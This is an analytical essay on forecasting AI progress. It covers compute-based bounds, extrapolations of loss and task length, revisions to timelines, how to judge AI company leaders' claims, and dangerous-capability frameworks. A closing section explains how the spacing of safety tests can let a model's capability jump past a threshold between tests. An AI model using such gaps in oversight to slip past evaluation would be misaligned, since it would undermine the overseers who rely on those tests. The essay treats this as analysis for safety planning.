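The top right entry is less compute than GPT-4 used, and the bottom left entry is 20 orders of magnitude larger. An earlier method, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", estimates training compute partly from the human brain. Barnett and Besiroglu criticized it partly because its estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their own corner entries span about as much, although both guesses would have to be at the edge of their range to reach either corner. The span is this wide because the exponent is small, so a twofold error in either input changes the compute about 90-fold.

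Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown, in which volunteers would read text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. Liu made a rough estimate from a 2023 online game called "Human or Not?", whose players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies a slowdown between 5 and 14. That is much lower than the staff's middle guess of 53, and using 10 instead raises the compute needed about 50,000-fold. However, Liu's estimate assumes that all the bots were as good as GPT-4, and several were weaker.

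The forecast also depends on the constants in the scaling law. Liu used Hoffmann's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024. The corrected law has a larger exponent, about 0.178, which lowers the compute needed to write a paper undetected from 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². Liu estimated that the larger run would cost 200 years of world GDP. At the same prices, the smaller one would cost about one year of it. Barnett had warned against trusting the original law too much.

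### The dates it gave

Barnett explained the method for a general audience in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. His central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable hard upper bound. He included a chart of possible dates but asked readers not to take it too seriously, partly because it still gave some probability to transformative AI having already arrived. He thought the most likely outcome was that the method would prove useless for forecasting.

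One commenter entered Barnett's central range for the compute requirement into an economic model of AI development and got dates between 2029 and 2044. With the same compute requirement but double the assumed returns to software research, the commenter got 2027 to 2033. The faster assumed progress made the late end of the range 11 years earlier.

Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT funded with half of world GDP would reach AGI in 2133, and concluded that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up GPT. The date is so late almost entirely because the calculation assumed no improvement in algorithms and no fall in the price of compute. If effective compute instead grew 15-fold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach Liu's requirement in early 2031. That is probably too early, since training budgets can't keep growing at the current rate for that long. But the two dates are a century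 apart, so a compute requirement is of little use for forecasting a date without a rate of progress.

### Sempere's review

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) thought the approach was elegant and recommended publication. He described its output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute, and wished the paper had made this clearer. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws would continue to hold. He also noted that Chinchilla's formula has four adjustable constants plus a floor, which gives it a lot of freedom to fit past data.

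Sempere then picked out three supporting assumptions. One is that the judge stops when the evidence is only just strong enough. He pointed out that this fails for a model that is nearly always convincing but occasionally makes an obvious mistake, like the strange hands in some AI images. Suppose that once in every 1,000 tokens a model writes something that it is a thousand times likelier to write than a person. The average evidence is 0.0069 per token, so by the formula an ideal judge decides after 333 tokens. But the judge learns almost nothing until the first mistake, which takes about 1,000 tokens. This threefold error makes the estimated compute about 1,250 times too high. Sempere didn't expect this assumption to introduce much error. That is reasonable for the length of text but not for the compute.

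Sempere was more irritated by the assumption of a constant slowdown, since a slow judge could notice the problem and start updating faster. He suspected that real judges also mistake some signs of a model for signs of a person. The remaining assumption is that language is ergodic, which roughly means that one long enough sample is representative of all the text its source could produce. Sempere accepted this as an approximation but wondered whether it would hold for texts that contain new scientific discoveries.

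A commenter on Barnett's post similarly objected that a significant new paper goes beyond all earlier papers, so a model that imitates existing papers perfectly might only rehash what people already know. The commenter also argued that the fitted floor is specific to one architecture and dataset and need not equal the entropy of human text. Barnett largely agreed with the criticisms but didn't think them devastating. He replied that a large enough model should approach the true entropy, although limits such as how much text it can read at once might prevent this. If they do, the model never becomes a perfect imitator, and the method may give no upper bound for long texts.

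### What survives the RL stage

Barnett and Besiroglu wrote before reasoning models existed. Their method relies on a model that imitates people, but RL trains a model to succeed at tasks. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning that no person would write, so a judge could identify it as a model within a few lines, even if it had solved a problem the judge couldn't.

The conversion from loss to length of text therefore applies only to the base model. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, so the conversion would give them almost the same k-performance, although o3 is much more capable.

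The upper bound still holds, because imitating people well enough would still be sufficient and RL only adds a route that takes less compute. But the bound is now too loose to help much with dates. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. With efficiency improving threefold a year for four years, that would be equivalent to about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2022 methods. This is six orders of magnitude short of the middle of the table, yet AI from 2026 has already contributed to proofs of famous conjectures.

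The assumption about growth in compute holds up better. A company that uses half of its training compute for RL has half as much for pretraining, but if compute grows 15-fold a year, this delays a given base model by only about three months.

### Why fast progress narrows the dates

The Direct Approach's compute estimates span 20 orders of magnitude, but they can still help forecast a date for AGI, because at 15-fold growth a year a company crosses each order in about ten months. The faster a company's compute grows, the less uncertainty this range adds to the date.

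For loss, too, the error in the date is the error in the threshold divided by the rate at which loss is falling. If a forecaster is wrong by 0.05 about the loss at which AGI arrives, the date is off by 2.3 years at OpenAI's old pace of 0.022 a year, and by about four months at the 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured from February 2026. At the new pace, two forecasters could disagree about the threshold by more than the difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and still give almost the same date.

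This also weakens the objection that loss misses what RL adds. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a loss about 0.024 lower. At that ratio, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o corresponds to about 0.05 of loss, or four months at the new pace. The ratio is very rough, because it comes from only two models and GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training. But it suggests that a forecast can leave out one large improvement in RL and still give a useful date.

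But the argument relies on an assumed pace, which is its least certain part. The table starts from a loss of about 0.78, which the fast trend reached at the end of November 2026, and extends three paces in straight lines. The middle pace is about four times the old pace, the low end of METR's range.

| Loss that counts as AGI | 0.022 a year | 0.09 a year | 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | mid-2030 | late 2027 | mid-2027 |
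| 0.65 | late 2032 | spring 2028 | autumn 2027 |
| 0.60 | early 2035 | late 2028 | early 2028 |

In the last column, moving the threshold by 0.10 changes the date by about eight months, while going back to the old pace changes it by three to seven years. An error in the pace also changes the date more when the threshold is further away. If the pace halved, the wait for 0.70 would grow from six months to a year, and the wait for 0.60 from 14 months to 28. The reply is therefore strongest for thresholds just below the loss of today's models.

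The fast pace could end when OpenAI's backlog of research runs out. It will also slow as the loss approaches its floor. On the invented curve, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the loss falls by 0.11 a year when it is 1.0 and by 0.027 a year when it is 0.70. At the slower rate, reducing the loss by another 0.05 takes about two years or more, even though compute is growing as fast as before. The straight-line forecasts don't account for this slowdown, so the dates in the table would be too early.

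People also disagree about the threshold by much more than 0.05. The lowest loss on Pachocki's map is 0.68, and his description of the abilities he expects at that loss is too vague to define AGI. Nobody has published a reason to think the threshold is 0.65 rather than 0.50. An error of 0.2 in the threshold would shift the date by about 15 months at the new pace and nine years at the old one. If AGI depends on an ability that neither lower loss nor RL produces, such as keeping a project on course for several months, the loss curve can't be used to predict a date at any pace.

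The reply seems to me mostly right about thresholds, because a vague threshold matters much less when progress is fast. But the date then depends almost entirely on the assumption that progress stays fast, so I think the reply is mostly wrong about dates.

### Dates from the length of tasks

Many forecasters extrapolate time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete half the time, instead of loss. They choose a length they consider enough for AGI, count the doublings needed to reach it, and multiply by the time each doubling takes.

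Suppose the best model can complete eight-hour tasks and the target is a task that takes a working year, about 2,000 hours. That is about 250 times as long, or about eight doublings.

| Assumptions | Months to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 32 |
| Same, with a target of three working years | 38 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 56 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 23 |
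| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% more | 46 |

Tripling the target adds only six months, for the same reason that a vague loss threshold makes little difference when progress is fast. The doubling time matters more, and estimates of it have changed a lot. METR first estimated seven months, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, models released in 2024 and 2025 doubled their time horizon about every 3.5 months.

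The last two rows concern whether each doubling gets easier or harder, which the data can't yet settle. The AI Futures Model, built by the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a parameter for this. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter alone could move the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is an AI for which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33, which makes it easier to understand but doesn't remove the uncertainty about the pace.

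The AI Futures group has acknowledged these weaknesses. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from a doubling time measured over the easy range would make forecasts of later progress too early.

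Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents could complete and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it delays the date by only about 20 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real task lengths grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the assumed doubling time is also too short, and the delay will keep growing.

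### How far the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months, and its revisions show how much the dates depend on recent evidence. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group released its forecasting model. The changes included shortening the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4 and the required task length from three years to one.

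In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) calculated that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. At that rate, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario had placed in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as its historical trend, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a probability under 4% of a speed-up that large by November.

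All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

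Lifland and colleagues reached similar dates by several methods. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and one based on how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. This agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the methods share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source, and most of the simple methods assume that a recent trend will continue.

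METR would not be surprised if the true pace at Anthropic were 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.6 times. Lifland and colleagues assume the lower figure for May 2026, so at that end of the range most of the surprise that moved their dates would disappear.

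## Judging a company's claim to see several generations ahead

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because of one report about what was happening inside Anthropic. Company staff see that kind of evidence first, and they also see the pilot runs, so it is reasonable to ask how much weight their claims about the next few models deserve. The public usually gets a sentence from an interview and none of the data behind it.

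### Six questions

| Question | Answer that raises confidence | Answer that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the forecast about? | Loss on a fixed text, or pass rates on named problems | "Smarter", or AGI |
| Which recipe does it assume? | The one the company is about to train | One that depends on methods nobody has tried |
| How far is it beyond the largest pilot? | Up to two generations for loss, one for abilities | Anything further |
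| What range does it give? | One narrow enough to turn out wrong | None, or "could take much longer" |
| When did the company write it down? | Before the run, in public | After the result, or only privately |
| How did its earlier forecasts do? | It published them all, including the misses | It published only the successes |

The limits in the third row come from cases described earlier. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across two generations, while in the Pythia backtest, forecasts of pass rates on mathematics problems held across only about one. The two-generation limit is generous because it rests on a single success.

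Marin's forecast for its 535-billion-parameter model does well on most of these questions, but Mark Chen's remark that GPT-4.5 matched OpenAI's projection does badly because OpenAI never published the projection.

Company leaders also have something to sell, so a general statement of optimism provides little information. Suppose a chief executive would express optimism in public 95% of the time if the company's pilot runs looked good, and 70% of the time if they looked poor. An outsider who thought the two cases equally likely should then move from 50% to about 58% after hearing an optimistic statement. A loss prediction registered in advance is much stronger evidence if it turns out to be accurate, since a company with a bad scaling law would rarely predict the loss to within 1%.

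### Altman on GPT-5

In spring 2024, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told students at Stanford that he could say "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. He was referring to general ability rather than performance on a particular test. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), he added that GPT-6 "can be" a lot smarter than GPT-5. The evidence would justify this weaker wording for the more distant model.

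Pilot runs of the planned recipe could have given OpenAI a good estimate of GPT-5's loss. To support the claim that the model would be "a lot smarter", the company would also have needed pass-rate forecasts like the one it made for GPT-4. OpenAI published neither a loss estimate nor pass-rate forecasts for GPT-5. Altman sounded less sure that summer at the Aspen Ideas Festival, where he said "We don't know yet", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says GPT-5 could be a "significant leap forward"*. The two statements are compatible, because someone can be sure that a model will be better without knowing by how much.

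OpenAI probably intended the model it released as GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, and it disappointed many users. The GPT-5 it released in August 2025 was much better than GPT-4. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's claims of record results in mathematics, coding and health, but METR's measurements are more useful because they come from outside the company. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at five minutes and GPT-5's at two hours and 17 minutes, a 27-fold increase. GPT-3's was nine seconds, so the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 33-fold.

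Altman was right, but a pretraining forecast would have been a poor reason for his confidence, because most of GPT-5's improvement came from reasoning and RL. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so he may have seen early results by the time he spoke at Stanford, and those would have been better evidence than any loss curve.

### OpenAI's warnings about biology and cybersecurity

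OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, defines levels of risk, so forecasts that use those levels are easier to check. A model at the "High" level in biology could meaningfully help a novice with basic training to create a biological or chemical threat. On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach this level. Its best released model at the time, o3, was below it. The next month OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it later described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* as the first model it treated as High in biology.

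The forecast came true within weeks, but it probably didn't take much foresight. OpenAI runs its biology tests while a model is still training, so it had very likely tested versions of the coming models when it published the warning. OpenAI also made both the forecast and the rating that fulfilled it. A company can treat a model as High out of caution, without proof that it has reached that level, and OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test.

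An experiment with novice volunteers would be stronger support. Some would attempt harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help and others without it, and researchers would repeat the experiment with increasingly capable models. OpenAI said it was investing in laboratory studies with novices but did not describe a series of this kind.

In December 2025 OpenAI issued a similar warning about hacking, saying it would plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. A model at that level can either build working attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins. As evidence, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) cites scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles. These rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

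The trend is steep, but a forecaster can't extend it far. The odds of solving a challenge (successes divided by failures) rose 8.6-fold, from 0.37 to 3.2. Another 8.6-fold rise would put the score at about 96%, where the test could no longer distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is extraordinary at it. The trend also compares a general model with one specialised for coding.

The warning was correct. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated several models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. But the warning had covered only High, and OpenAI didn't raise the possibility of the next level, Critical, until a model that might reach it already existed. At that level a model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested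 a coming model, Astra, over a few days and concluded that it could not rule out Critical. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and said this supported the Critical rating.

### Altman's "Three Observations"

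In his February 2025 essay on the economics of AI, *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that a company can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". He added that the scaling laws that predict these gains are accurate over many orders of magnitude.

The last part is a fair description of pretraining loss, since GPT-4's forecast covered four orders of magnitude. "Arbitrary amounts" goes far beyond any experiment, because nobody can test a scaling law at a size nobody has trained. Altman's "intelligence" can't mean loss, because on a scaling law each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, whereas a logarithm would give equal gains. He must have meant some scale of ability that he didn't name.

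His "resources" include training compute, data and the compute used for answering. If one stops helping, a defender of the claim can credit the next gain to another. To test the claim fairly, researchers would choose an ability index in advance, increase one resource over several orders of magnitude while holding the others fixed, and check whether each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. The comparison of Llama 3 models described earlier is a small version of this test, although it covers only one company's models and only pretraining compute.

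Progress since the essay has been more continuous than predictable. Epoch AI's ability index has no visible break in 2026, but OpenAI's loss departed sharply from its old trend in February of that year.

Altman also said that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, citing a 150-fold drop in price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over about 16 months, a tenfold annual fall gives only a 22-fold drop, so the drop he cites is about seven times larger than his rule predicts. Prices depend on competition and profit margins as well as technology, and a scaling experiment can't predict competition or margins.

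### Dates for AI that matches top experts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given dates for future AI capabilities since at least 2023. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes him from that year as saying that a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation could arrive in two or three years. In October 2024 he gave a date for a more demanding target, "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. At Davos in January 2025 he dropped that caveat and said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

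The definition of powerful AI is unusually concrete for a forecast of this kind. The model would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any tool a person can use at a computer, and work on its own for hours, days or weeks.

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote on its website that "we expect" powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In the submission to the White House that this page announced, Anthropic (2025) wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", based on current research trajectories. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by spring 2027, the first statement will have been wrong, but the second won't, because it gives only an earliest date. Newspapers usually quote the bolder version, so a reader who wants to score a claim is better off checking the original document.

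In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued from scaling laws and a decade of smooth improvement. If that improvement continues, he wrote, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He added that AI already speeds up work on Anthropic's next model by writing much of the company's code, and that AI might build its successors on its own within one or two years. He also acknowledged that powerful AI could be considerably further away.

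Pilot runs could support only the first of these reasons, and only for loss, which Kaplan doesn't want companies to rely on alone. To support the claim about abilities, Anthropic would need to backtest the method behind its dates, for example by applying it to the models it had in 2022 and publishing how well it predicted abilities in 2024 and 2026. To support the claim about the feedback loop, it would need to measure how much faster research goes with AI than without it. METR's October 2026 assessment is the closest public attempt at this.

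An earlier forecast that Amodei made about code, in March 2025, can be partly checked. He predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. A contributor to *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection on LessWrong, concluded that he was probably wrong, though the true share might be quite high. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's own products. The prediction therefore came true at his own company after about ten months, and later, if at all, elsewhere.

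As of early December 2026, AI meets part of the definition of powerful AI. It has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which few Nobel-level scientists could have done. By OpenAI's figures, it still falls short of working alone for weeks, since the company's agents finished under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October. The window in the White House submission runs until the end of 2027. The earliest predicted date has slipped a little, from 2026 in the October 2024 forecast to early 2027, based on "1–2 years" from January 2026. Pachocki's remark about pretraining advances in 2027 also gives only an earliest date.

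Altman has changed his approach more than Amodei has. At Stanford he said he had given up trying to predict when AGI would arrive because the term was too loose. Less than a year later, Gizmodo reports, he told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He may have learned something in between, but he published no measurement that would explain the change.

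### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders said would take six months took six to 18.

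Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem in about 2054.

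Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Outside forecasters did better by other measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Only the forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, missed by as much as 20 points. These forecasts did not require access to a company's pilot runs. The *AI 2027* scenario also came from outside the labs, and by Todd's summary, progress has gone at 70% to 90% of its pace. However, the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic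 was earning about $65 billion.

A habit of optimism would have given the leaders the same good record even if they hadn't seen their scaling experiments. Epoch AI's index sped up by about 90% in 2024, so a leader who always claimed that progress would go twice as fast as the old trend would have been about 5% too high. The period contains only one acceleration, so we can't use it to distinguish people who foresaw the acceleration from people who always predict one.

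Todd's mistakes support the same conclusion. He placed his forecasts between the old trend and the faster one, and he treated a benchmark rise from 10% to 20% as much bigger than one from 2% to 4%, though they are the same size on a logarithmic scale. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 using public data, and his forecasts improved.

It is even harder to credit scaling experiments with forecasting the mathematics results. Pilot models don't solve famous open problems, so a team fitting curves to their scores would have had only zeros. Todd says Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough, and that he did so in July 2025.

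Todd's scoring also covers only short forecasts. If the same ratio applied to long ones, Anthropic's "late 2026", written about 21 months ahead, would mean any time from late 2026 to mid-2030. Too few long-range forecasts from company leaders have reached their predicted dates to know whether it does. Leaders also differ a great deal in accuracy. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which was too early by most definitions.

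### Where safety rules already depend on forecasts

The forecasts in companies' safety frameworks matter more in practice than the dates company leaders give. A company can't run every dangerous-ability test on a model every day, so between tests it has to assume that the model won't improve enough to cross a dangerous threshold. The first versions of the frameworks quantified this assumption by requiring new tests whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor.

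| Framework | New tests after effective compute grows | Share of a hundredfold step | Time at 15-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2-fold | 15% | 3 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | 30% | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | 39% | 8 months |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a time limit of about three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without more pretraining. Anthropic's October 2024 version changed this to six months' worth of such improvements. In every case, the company relied on a forecast that reached less than half a generation ahead.

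The companies have since rewritten all three documents. In its later versions, Google DeepMind promises regular testing but omits the sixfold figure, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite gives more weight to regular public risk reports. Effective compute has also become a worse trigger for new tests, because a rule based on pretraining alone would not have required them for o3 after GPT-4o.

The longer a company waits between tests, the lower it has to set its alarm. Suppose it considers a model dangerous once it succeeds at half of a set of hacking tasks, and that the odds of success usually rise 2.7-fold between tests. An alarm at 27% would then leave room for one usual increase. To leave room for an increase twice as large on a logarithmic scale, the company would have to set the alarm at 12%. OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose from 27% to 76% in three months, which is slightly larger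 than that. The same increase in odds from 12% would have taken the model to 54%, just past the 50% threshold.

A company can protect itself by testing more often, and OpenAI tests its models during training. Testing more often shortens the forecast further but leaves the company less time to respond to what it finds. With Astra, OpenAI had only days between its first worrying results and its decision to restrict its own use of the model.
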